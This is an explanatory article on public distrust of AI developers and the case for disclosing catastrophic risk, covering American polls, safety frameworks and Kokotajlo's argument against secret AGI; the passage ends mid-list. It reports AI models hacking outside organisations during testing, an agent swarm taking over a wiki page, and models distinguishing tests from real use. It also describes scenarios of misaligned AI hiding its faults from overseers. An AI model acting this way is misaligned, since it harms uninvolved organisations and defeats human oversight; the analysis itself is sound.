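# Public trust in AI developers and the case for transparency about catastrophic risk

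## What AI developers know that the public does not

AI developers are the companies and laboratories that train advanced general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A single general-purpose model can write software, answer a medical question or operate a computer, whereas older programs each did one job. Few companies can afford to build frontier models, which are the most capable models of their time. Those companies hold most of the evidence about how dangerous the models are or may become, and few people trust them. For years, disclosure about catastrophic risk (the chance of mass death, vast damage or a loss of human control over AI) depended on developers' voluntary promises, but some governments have now begun to require it by law.

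### The companies and their warnings

As of December 2026, the three leading AI developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Meta and several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, also train large models.

The leading companies say openly that they are heading toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system about as capable as skilled people across nearly all mental work, though each words it differently. In its charter, OpenAI commits to trying to build AGI directly and defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google (2025) said it was on the path to AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", which it thought could arrive within the coming years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, talks of a "country of geniuses in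 a datacenter". According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote in January 2026 that if progress continued at the same pace, AI would surpass humans at essentially everything within a few years.

Leaders of AI companies have warned for years that AI could be catastrophic. On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited living computer scientists. Meta's leaders did not sign. The center's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that people found such fears hard to voice, and that the statement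 was meant to show how many experts shared them. It recorded the signatories' opinion but gave no probability, date or evidence, and revealed nothing about their own models.

The warnings of September 2026 were more specific. According to ABC7 New York's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), Amodei cautioned that a swarm of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. Altman wrote that AI development "should be slower than it otherwise could be". A few days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that no laboratory had solved monitoring and alignment (getting an AI system to try to do the right thing by human standards) well enough to keep scaling up its models at full speed for much longer.

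### How AI could cause a catastrophe

The easiest danger to picture is misuse, in which someone uses a model to do harm that would otherwise be beyond their skill. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advisers from more than 30 countries, says that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. The other main worry is cyberattack, since a model that can find flaws in software can also help to exploit them. Anthropic reported in 2025 that hackers, very likely working for the Chinese state, had used its AI in an attack on about 30 companies and government agencies.

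In a loss-of-control scenario, AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. This can happen without a malicious user. Bengio and colleagues, working from evidence published before December 2025, judged that the systems of that time lacked the necessary abilities but were gaining some of them. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI startup, and within days Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing. ABC7 New York noted that people had disabled some of the guardrails in these cases. Both incidents fall far short of permanent loss of control, but they happened outside the laboratory and affected organisations that had no part in the tests.

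AI could also speed up AI research. Developers already use their models to help design and build the next ones, and if the models took over most of that work, their abilities might grow faster than anyone could test the models or make them safe. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human labour. People still set the priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed a human to step in at least once. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but it concedes that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

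### What outsiders cannot see

Research of this kind goes on inside the company, often with models that nobody else can use. This is an example of a wider problem that economists call information asymmetry, in which one party to a decision knows much more than the others. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems came up during development and how the model performed in internal tests. Policymakers and independent scientists rely on what developers choose or are required to tell them.

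In most sciences, an outsider who doubts a result can repeat the experiment. In AI, that would mean training a leading model from scratch, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Outsiders do test the models that companies sell, but the leading companies have more capable systems in-house. One of the models involved in the Hugging Face break-in was a system that OpenAI was still testing internally, so it affected another company before any customer could try it.

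Near misses are even harder to learn about, because they are recorded in the developer's own logs. According to Kahn, evidence emerged in early September 2026 that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had not disclosed it. Developers' forecasts can also rest on evidence the public cannot see. Pachocki expects the present speed of progress to continue into recursive self-improvement "based on internal results", but the essay does not include those results.

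Developers have legitimate reasons for some secrecy, such as protecting trade secrets and making their models harder to attack. Secrecy can also hide bad practice, such as training on material the company had no licence to use. Developers themselves have poor and incomplete evidence about their models, and the public sees only a fraction of it. Nobody can yet reliably determine why a model produced a given output, and models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a developer can test in good faith and still miss a dangerous ability.

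Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, illustrates this gap. Early signs during training suggested that the model would be unusually capable. According to its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic held a 24-hour safety review before letting staff use an early version widely, a step it had never taken before. The company worried that the model might damage its own computer systems. The model passed, and internal use began on February 24, 2026. Anthropic's testers then found that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The company decided against a general release and gave access to a limited set of partners who maintain important software, so that they could find and repair weaknesses first.

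Anthropic published its account of Mythos Preview on April 7, six weeks after its staff had started using the model. The account is candid in places about reckless actions by early versions and faults that Anthropic found in its own safety processes. The company concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. It also concluded that the model was not speeding up AI research enough to cross Anthropic's own danger threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. Amodei later wrote that Mythos Preview had proved AI models to be tools of "global and national strategic consequence". For those six weeks, the people best placed to know that were mostly Anthropic's employees. The company has since built stronger systems, and it still cautions on its page for *Claude Mythos 5.2* that making models as capable as Mythos Preview generally available carries risks.

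### The vocabulary of disclosure

Disclosure means giving outsiders information that the developer holds. The outsiders may be the public, or a regulator or auditor who keeps the details confidential, so a company can disclose a great deal without publishing it.

Developers most often publish this information in a system card, also called a model card, which comes with a model and reports its tests, abilities, limits and safeguards. The system card for Mythos Preview is more than 240 pages long. But according to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published the results of its safety tests, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card.

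A safety framework is a developer's published policy, covering more than one model, on which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them, such as tightening security or holding back a release. Examples include OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated such a document in 2025. The frameworks differ in which risks they cover and in what the company must do if a model crosses a threshold.

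A risk report is a developer's periodic account of the evidence on how much catastrophic risk its models pose now and in the near future, whereas a framework sets out what the developer intends to do. Anthropic commits in its policy to publishing risk reports regularly, and to explaining what has changed whenever it releases a model significantly more capable than those in the last report.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. It is narrower and more demanding than a system card, in which a developer can list fifty test results and leave readers to draw their own conclusions. In a safety case, the developer has to state the conclusion and show how the evidence supports it, so critics can challenge specific steps in the argument.

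In each of these documents the developer describes itself. In a third-party assessment, an outside body with access to evidence the public cannot see checks the developer's claims. The value of this check depends on that access. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several outside groups, including government organisations, to test for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, among other risks. A tester who can only question a model learns only how it behaves under test. To find out whether the developer has described its internal incidents honestly, an assessor would need the company's records and the freedom to question its staff.

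### Trust, trustworthiness and openness

The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a lecture mainly about financial audit, objected to defending disclosure as a way to build trust, as people often do. Being trusted is different from being trustworthy, which means deserving trust, and people often misjudge who or what deserves it. Professional investors handed billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, while some parents refused a measles vaccine that was much safer than the disease. Opinion polls record people's attitudes, so they are no evidence of who deserves trust. Better evidence is hard to get because untrustworthy people have good reason to hide it.

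O'Neill advised people to aim for well-placed trust by looking for evidence of honesty, competence, reliability and motive, and by judging particular claims and promises instead of whole professions. People can judge AI developers the same way. Someone might reasonably believe a company's test results but doubt its promise to stop training if the results turn bad. A company might also lose public confidence by publishing an alarming finding, even while giving people a good reason to believe its next report.

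The word "open" causes a different confusion. In AI it often describes a model whose developer has released the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who has the weights can run, study and alter the model on their own machines. That helps researchers, but as Bengio and colleagues explain, nobody can recall the weights after release, and users can remove the safeguards more easily and work where no one is monitoring them. Releasing a model's weights is separate from being open about its risks. Anthropic published a long account of Mythos Preview's dangers but did not release the model to the public. A developer could also release the weights or the code while saying very little about what its tests had found.

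### Five views

Five views recur in arguments over what developers should do with their private knowledge, and some people hold more than one of them.

Advocates of candour want developers to tell the public plainly what they know and expect, including what frightens them. Others want the law to require disclosure and outsiders to check it, because companies now "both do the homework and grade the homework", as the policy researcher Peter Wildeford told Transformer. People who want binding limits consider both measures insufficient, since a company can still do something dangerous even if the public is well informed. Sceptics suspect that the warnings are marketing or are themselves harmful. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, complains in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) that talk of existential risk draws attention away from existing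 dangers, such as military AI. Defenders of secrecy argue that some findings should stay confidential, because the details that would let an expert check a claim about biological weapons could also help somebody build one.

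## How far the public trusts AI developers, and why it matters for governance

Most Americans do not trust the companies that develop AI. Polls run since 2025 by universities, broadcasters, research institutes and one of the developers have all found this. The share of people who trust the companies ranges from 15% to about a third across the polls, and falls below a tenth if only strong trust counts. For the reason O'Neill gave, polls cannot show whether the companies deserve more trust, but they give some idea of how many people would believe a developer about a danger they cannot check for themselves.

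### The American polls

In the largest survey, commissioned by Anthropic (2026), the polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 people aged 16 and over online between November 1 and December 11, 2025. Only 15% said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI's development and use. Every other institution listed scored higher, most only slightly. State and local government got 19%, the federal government and international bodies 20% each, and independent experts 43%. Anthropic had little to gain from publishing such a figure about its own industry, so there is no special reason to doubt it. The survey's findings on regulation call for a little more caution, because Anthropic announced them alongside its policy proposals and they support those proposals.

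Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults between February 17 and 23, 2026. It asked how much confidence they had in "U.S. companies to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly", and 59% answered "not too much" or "none". The total was the same in August 2024, even though the share of adults who use AI chatbots rose from about a third to about half between the two surveys (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Pew changed the chatbot question slightly in that time, but the rise is too large for the new wording to explain much of it.

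Gallup and Bentley University ask the broader question of whether businesses in general will use AI responsibly. In 2023, only 21% of Americans trusted them "a lot" or "some" to do so. By May 2025, when Gallup surveyed 3,007 adults, the figure had reached 31%, and Gallup's *Trust in Businesses' Use of AI Improves Slightly* (2025) described a public growing more comfortable with the technology. The figure then fell to 27%, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). The overall drop is small, but among adults under 30 trust fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%.

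Unfamiliarity cannot be the whole reason, since adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT. In Anthropic's survey, however, the 6% of Americans who use AI every day both at work and at home were more trusting of every institution, including AI companies. Early adopters may have liked the technology more to begin with.

Trust in the companies' leaders is no higher. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45% had none. The university released the poll on September 30, soon after that month's warnings about rogue AI agents. A CNBC survey published in August asked more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted each of nine technology executives to act responsibly on AI. As Wilkins reports in *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*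 (2026), none won the trust of a majority. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the most trusted, at 35%. Some 69% said they did not trust Sam Altman, and 81% did not trust Alex Karp of the data company Palantir.

People distrust AI companies partly because of what they think the companies want. In a May 2026 poll by CBS News (2026), 71% of Americans said AI companies were trying to encourage the use of AI to make scientific and medical advances, and 68% said to make tasks easier. But 78% said the companies were trying to replace human workers, and the same share said they were trying to give themselves more power. In March, a Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 76% of adults thought businesses were not doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI, while 12% thought they were. That question concerned everyday uses of AI, so it is only indirect evidence that people want to know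 more about catastrophic risk.

### How the question changes the answer

Differences between the questions explain why these percentages look inconsistent. Much depends on whether the answer "some" counts as confidence. Pew's respondents could choose "a great deal", "quite a bit", "some", "not too much" or "none". A headline writer could report that 33% of Americans have confidence in AI companies by counting "some", or 8% by leaving it out.

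| Poll | Trust in whom, and to do what | Strong | Some | Little or none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | US companies, to develop and use AI responsibly | 8% | 25% | 59% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | US government, to regulate AI effectively | 5% | 20% | 67% |
| Gallup, May 2025 | Businesses, to use AI responsibly | 3% | 28% | 69% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Leaders of AI companies, no task named | 3% | 21% | 74% |

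How institutions rank can also depend on what a survey asks them to be trusted with. When Anthropic asked whom people trusted to make decisions about AI, the federal government ranked above AI companies, by 20% to 15%. When Pew asked about confidence in how well each would perform, the government ranked lower. 67% had little or no confidence in it to regulate AI effectively, while 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The surveys used different samples and neither gap is large, but the results are compatible. Someone can expect the government to regulate badly and still prefer that it have the final say rather than a company, if only because voters can remove a government.

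The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that has called for a pause in advanced AI development, surveyed Americans on who should determine the development of expert-level and superhuman AI. International scientific organisations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organisations took the top three places on both lists, and the companies building the technology came fourth.

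Whom the question is about also matters. Many of Gallup's respondents will have taken "businesses" to mean an employer that screens job applications with software, or a bank with a chatbot, and not a handful of laboratories in California. Other pollsters ask about the technology itself. In a February poll with *The Economist*, YouGov (2026) found that 58% of Americans had little or no trust in AI. That is almost the same as Pew's figure for the companies, though a person might well trust a chatbot's recipe but not its maker's safety promises. On November 13, YouGov asked Americans directly to rate "the leaders of major AI companies" (*How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders*, 2026). O'Neill's objection applies to that wording too.

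General favourability is an even looser measure of trust. Most Britons have a negative opinion of AI firms, according to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*, published in the autumn of 2026; Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, put the share at three in five. But tobacco and gambling firms were far more unpopular. That comparison helps in interpreting the American numbers, because a poor score for AI companies on its own might reflect only a low opinion of big business. The international evidence is older and narrower. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, using Ipsos surveys in about 30 countries, found that 47% of people in 2024 were confident that AI companies would protect their personal data, down from 50% a year earlier. That share is far higher than for any of the trusting answers in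 the American polls, but protecting data is a much more modest task than deciding the future of AI.

### What low trust could cost

One worry is that people will reject AI. Gallup argued in 2025 that how businesses handled public concerns would help determine whether people embraced or resisted the technology. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac, said of the September poll that the industry "needs to give people a reason to welcome AI". Pew's figures only partly support this argument, because use has grown while confidence has stayed flat. Among adults who do not use chatbots, the most common major reason was a lack of interest, given by 60%, while 54% cited concern about their personal information and 45% cited distrust of chatbots' accuracy.

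For governance, it matters more whether anyone can rely on what developers say and promise, because self-regulation depends on it. A safety framework in which a company promises to hold back a dangerous model won't reassure people who doubt that the company would do it. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues, argued that the industry's existing norms were not enough, and that developers could earn trust only through verifiable claims, meaning statements that come with enough evidence for outsiders to check them. On that account, low trust is a sign that self-regulation lacks a way to verify developers' claims, which better public relations would not provide. The public seems to hold a similar view. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed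 it.

A developer may also need people to believe a warning quickly. In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993), the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that once trust is lost, no way of communicating about a risk will satisfy people. He contrasted medicines and X-rays, whose risks patients accepted because they trusted doctors, with nuclear power, whose managers the public did not trust.

AI is an unusual case, however, because the managers themselves are raising the alarm, and much of the public agrees with them while distrusting them. Quinnipiac found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival and that 74% distrusted the leaders of AI companies, so at least 47% held both opinions. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reported in September that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people.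 Neither poll can show whether the companies' warnings persuaded anyone or whether the fear came from elsewhere. But people seem able to take the danger seriously without trusting the companies' leaders.

Specific claims are harder for the public to believe, and reassuring ones are probably the hardest. If a developer announced that one of its models had escaped a test environment and that engineers had contained it, outsiders would have little evidence beyond the company's word. About three-quarters of Americans would start with little or no trust in the person making the announcement. Some people might ignore good advice, and others might panic over an incident that really was over.

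Promises to slow down have to convince rival developers. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), treated safety as a collective action problem. All developers might prefer that everyone take care, but each can gain by cutting corners while the others don't. The paper lists confidence that other companies will do their part among the conditions that make cooperation more likely. Altman's call for slower development changes little unless rivals believe OpenAI will act on it.

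Opinion polls are weak evidence on this point, because they don't measure what one laboratory believes about another. But public distrust could still block an agreement among competitors to slow down. Such an agreement resembles a cartel, and a politician who wanted to permit one would have to defend it to voters, most of whom think the companies want more power.

Lastly, distrust may produce bad rules. *Regulation and Distrust* (Philippe Aghion, Yann Algan and colleagues, 2010) compared countries and found that those with less trust had more regulation. In its model, people who expect businesses to behave badly demand more government intervention, even when they know that the government is corrupt. Heavy regulation then discourages trust from forming, so a country can get stuck with too little trust and too much regulation. The study was about trust in society at large and predates concerns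 about frontier models. If the pattern carried over to AI, an angry public might push legislators into hasty, poorly targeted rules.

Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) found that 30% of Americans were angry about AI in August 2026, up from 19% in late 2024. Yet most people's demands are fairly measured. CBS News concluded from its September poll that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 47% chose slowing down and 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. The Future of Life Institute found the most support for a halt, with just under two-thirds of adults favouring an immediate pause until developers had proved safety. Whether rules are hasty probably depends more on what legislators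 have ready when an incident happens than on how much the public distrusts Anthropic or Google.

### The case for distrust

Low trust may be a sensible response to the facts, though all of these arguments treat it as a problem to solve. Developers hold most of the evidence, assess their own work and have sometimes kept quiet about incidents. Raising trust without changing any of that would reassure the public without making it safer. The political scientist Pippa Norris, whose position is close to O'Neill's, argues in *In Praise of Skepticism* (2022) that credulity can do as much damage as cynicism.

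Distrust is also useful if it makes people insist on oversight. When Anthropic's survey asked what would best ensure that AI serves humanity, 47% put legal liability for harm among their top three choices, 44% chose putting safety ahead of growth, and 29% chose independent watchdogs with real power. Liability and watchdogs work whether or not anyone believes what a company says. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), based on interviews with 1,320 adults in June and July, found that 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% thought it had done too much.

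It is less clear that distrust creates this demand. If it did, people who trusted AI companies more should want less regulation. Anthropic's daily users did trust the companies more, but 74% of them wanted the government involved in AI, compared with 71% of the whole sample. They also trusted the government more, which complicates the comparison. Even so, the result suggests that support for oversight could persist even if trust in the companies recovered.

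Distrusting all AI companies equally also discourages honesty, because a company that reports its failures is believed no more than one that hides them and so loses a reason to keep reporting them. Most pollsters ask about AI companies as a group, so they cannot tell how far the public distinguishes between them. The CNBC survey hints that young adults make some distinctions, since Nadella did much better than Karp, but fame and politics may explain the difference as easily as their safety records.

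### Distrust of the overseers

Most Americans doubt that the government, the obvious overseer of AI, will regulate it effectively. In Pew's survey, the share with little or no confidence in the government to do so rose from 62% in 2024 to 67% in 2026, while confidence in companies did not change. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that two-thirds of the 2,064 adults whom CBS and YouGov interviewed in May 2026 thought government policy would probably or certainly fail to ensure that AI is used appropriately.

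Changing the party in power would not obviously help. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults that the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC ran from September 24 to 28. Only 31% approved of President Trump's handling of AI. Asked which party would handle it better, 23% chose the Democrats and 21% the Republicans, but 39% trusted neither. About eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control.

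This is close to the pattern that Aghion and colleagues described, in which people call for intervention by a state they do not trust. Partisanship may explain part of it. Gottfried and colleagues found that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI, a reversal since 2024. Annenberg found that Democrats were also more likely to say the government had done too little, by 80% to 58%. Many of them may have been objecting to the current administration rather than to regulation itself. If so, some of the distrust will shift to the other party at the next change of president, and trust that depends on who is president is a poor basis for rules that companies are supposed to follow for decades.

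People seem more willing to accept an overseer that is somewhat independent of both the companies and politicians. Independent experts were by far the most trusted group in Anthropic's survey. A Harris poll for Harvard's Center for American Political Studies found that 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026). However, Balara (2025) reported in *Fox News Poll* that although eight in ten registered voters wanted careful development, they agreed on little about who should regulate AI. In Annenberg's spring survey, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead, 15% preferred the states, and a third were not sure.

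Even the experts' 43% is less than a majority. Because they are independent, they can examine a developer's internal records only if the company allows it or a government requires it. A public that would rather rely on experts therefore still has to depend on either companies or governments, both of which it distrusts.

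## The view that developers should say openly what they know and expect

Developers could ease this difficulty without waiting for a law or an auditor by telling the public what they know about their models and what they expect to happen. Many of the people asking them to do so have worked inside the companies or tested their models from outside. They give several reasons, each supporting a somewhat different kind of disclosure.

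### What people exposed to a danger are owed

The moral argument is that developers owe the public an honest account of the danger from AI, including how likely they think it is. Leading figures at AI companies think their technology might kill everyone. Most of the people at risk never agreed to it, and they can't escape it by not using AI. Someone who doesn't know about a danger can't object to it, prepare for it or vote for a politician who promises to reduce it.

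William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years, argues in *Principles for the AGI Race* that anyone whose decision risks disaster should seek the broadest legitimate authority that circumstances allow, ideally including the public and people in other countries. In Saunders' view, a general fear that enemies might learn something does not justify secrecy without specific intelligence about a threat. Saunders also argues that people with vast sums at stake should not decide alone, and has the same doubt about those who have worked for years to make a system safe, because they struggle to think critically about what could still go wrong.

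The argument also has a democratic version, which applies equally to people who think the companies' fears of catastrophe are overblown. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later advised the White House on AI, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, set it out in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). The leading companies all say that society should decide AI policy democratically, but the public and even many experts don't know what the companies are building, so they cannot deliberate about it. An uninformed public might pass harmful laws or fail to pass necessary ones.

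Some people in the industry accept this view. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), which has co-authors at Google DeepMind, argues that managing the risks requires up-to-date information that developers hold. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* says that published safety policies and system cards could help policymakers judge whether further regulation is warranted.

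### Mistakes that insiders miss

A developer can be honest and still be wrong about its own model. Outside experts know different things and have less reason to want the model released, but they can find mistakes only in evidence they can see. Transformer gives the example of an update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's tests missed the problem, and outsiders might have caught it.

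METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has some direct experience of how restricted access limits an evaluation. In 2026 it published a report on the risk of losing control of AI at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, using evidence that the companies supplied. One of the evaluators describes the process in Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*. METR had to show that each request was obviously connected to the risk. It could ask whether a model reasoned in a form that humans can't read, but it couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training in detail. A friend of the evaluator compared this to inspecting a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owner whether any doors might be unlocked.

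The companies could also redact what they had shared, so for months only a very small group at METR could discuss all of it. In one exercise, a single employee spent three weeks hiding what he was learning from his own manager. The evaluators had far better access than the public gets, but when they could finally talk to a wider range of colleagues, considerations came up that they had not thought of. The account doesn't say whether any of these changed METR's conclusions.

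In Saunders's ranking of the evidence a developer might offer that a system is safe, an argument that no independent person has examined comes second from the bottom, just above a general impression that the system is probably fine. By this reasoning, developers should disclose test results, training details and safety cases, because experts can't check an executive's statement of fear, however sincere.

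### Time to prepare

Some harms are much smaller if people are ready for them. A developer may see a dangerous ability in its model months before anyone else has it, and an early warning lets others use those months to prepare. Transformer argues that a company whose model can explain new routes to a biological weapon should tell biosecurity experts and officials at once. Peter Wildeford, who complained that companies check their own work, wants them to tell the public sooner after they first notice such an ability.

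Anthropic's partners got that kind of head start with Mythos Preview. They needed to know early and in detail, but most people could have done nothing with the information. The need to prepare justifies telling the public only when preparation depends on the public or its representatives, for example when a legislature has to pay for it.

### Kokotajlo's argument against secret AGI

Kokotajlo made a fuller case against secrecy in April 2025, in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He imagines a company that reaches AGI (in his usage, AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task) and tells almost nobody.

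He thought there was a good chance of AGI before 2030, and guessed that developers typically announced a frontier capability three to nine months after first achieving it. He predicted that the leaders of an AGI project would try to lengthen that delay while using the system to automate their research and build still more powerful ones. They would fear a public backlash, competitors racing harder to catch up, and a government that might shut them down. Few employees would need to know, because the AI would be doing much of the work.

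A few dozen people would then have to determine whether the AI was aligned. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would read their reports and decide which worries to take seriously. Kokotajlo expected even a power-hungry company to tell the president about the project, because a president who first heard of it from a whistleblower might stop it, while one who already knew would regard the whistleblower as a traitor.

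Kokotajlo thought the most likely result was a misaligned superhuman AI that the small group believed to be safe. Some kinds of misalignment lead a system to stop people from noticing or fixing the fault. A single fault like that could be catastrophic in a system that is more capable than its overseers and has access to everything. If the AI did turn out to be aligned, the same few people would hold unprecedented power, which they could use to take over the government. Even well-meaning leaders might be tempted to ask the AI how to avoid prosecution for risks they had taken earlier.

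He had once believed that openness would set off a race that the most reckless competitor would win. By 2025 he thought rivals were already racing about as hard as they could. He also expected the Chinese government to learn through spying whatever the American public was not told. Soviet spies had reported to Stalin on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, while its work was kept secret from Congress.

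Much of this is prediction, and Kokotajlo offers no data for the three to nine months. Anthropic published its account of Mythos Preview only six weeks after staff began using it, although the model's abilities must have emerged somewhat earlier, during training. The claim about rivals matters more to the argument. A competitor that is holding back because it thinks AGI is far off could still speed up if it learns that someone has built it.

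His account of a few people making the decisions has some support from inside OpenAI. Saunders recalls that the first draft of the company's Preparedness Framework defined a "Critical" level of risk, which included AI that might set off runaway self-improvement, but left open whether OpenAI would release such a system. A senior executive asked, in effect, whether Saunders couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several colleagues objected, and OpenAI committed not to release a system at that level unless it could first reduce the risk. The chief executive remained the main decision-maker on whether a system was safe enough and could overrule the safety advisers. The public learned of the exchange only because Saunders resigned and described it.

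### From four measures to total transparency

Kokotajlo wanted chief executives to promise publicly not to train AGI in secret. He also wanted companies to publish the best scores of their internal models once they passed a certain level, and to give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model in internal use. Each company would keep an up-to-date safety case open to public comment, and its employees could criticise it online without asking permission. He estimated that this would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower into checking the models. He conceded that the same small group would still make the decisions, and that some dangerous people would learn things sooner.

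His earlier proposals with Ball asked for less, partly because the two disagreed about regulation. They had taken different views of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. The four measures they agreed on could be law or voluntary commitments:

- A developer would tell the public when it first observed a major new capability, as defined in its own safety plan, but not how it had achieved it. A government institute could make the announcement without naming the company.
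- Developers would publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow, so that users could tell a fault from intended behaviour.
- They would publish their safety cases, with sensitive parts removed, for comment and not for a regulator's approval.
- Employees who reported extreme risks or breaches of the law would have legal protection.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project went much further, recommending that nearly all AI research be published as it happens, including code, algorithms and experiments. Only the model weights, some data and a little other sensitive information would stay secret. The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, part of the project's proposed deal between the United States and China, argues that this would weaken the incentive to race, because a company that found a better algorithm would immediately share it with every competitor. It roughly estimates that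 67% of algorithmic advances would leak to secret projects, compared with 14% under the strictest security it considers.

METR's evaluator, who likes the idea, admits that it would mean forcing some of the world's most powerful companies to give up very valuable intellectual property. No developer would do that just to be candid. It is much easier to argue that a responsible company could adopt Ball and Kokotajlo's four measures now, since it would reveal what its models can do but not its methods.

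### Explaining why they build it

Several developers say that misaligned AI could cause human extinction and admit that they don't know how to align a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. Yet they keep trying to build one. According to a proposal debated on an internet forum, this could be reasonable only in special circumstances, for instance if someone more reckless would otherwise build one first. The proposal is therefore that each developer should state publicly that its work is dangerous, which circumstances justify it, and what it would have to observe before it stopped.

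Some commenters liked the aim but wanted a less demanding version. They suggested that a company could publish a page with its leaders' estimates of the chance that AI kills more than a billion people and the chance that the company's own AI does. Even a very optimistic page would be useful, because critics would know exactly what they disagreed with.

Others worried that speaking openly would hurt a company. If one company admitted to a 10% chance of killing a billion people while a rival dismissed such talk as fearmongering, business customers might prefer the rival, and regulators might go after the honest company. One reply was that chief executives had already said such things in interviews without obvious harm to their sales. Another was that companies could publish their statements simultaneously, although competition law might prevent this. A commenter also pointed out that OpenAI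 had already published an essay on the benefits and dangers of AGI. That essay left out the conditions for stopping, which were the most useful part of the proposal.

### Warnings from staff

Much of what the public has heard about developers' private fears has come from employees. In May 2024 it emerged that departing OpenAI staff risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed agreements not to criticise the company. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign, putting nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a Berlin group that supports whistleblowers in AI. OpenAI announced within days that it would not enforce the clause, according to SiliconANGLE's *In public letter, former OpenAI researchers urge increased transparency on AI risks* (2024).

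On June 4, 2024, Kokotajlo, Saunders and 11 others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, by TIME's count. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. The signatories argued that without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. They said whistleblower law gave them little help because it mostly protected people who reported crimes, and many of the risks they feared came from legal activity.

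They asked companies to make four commitments:

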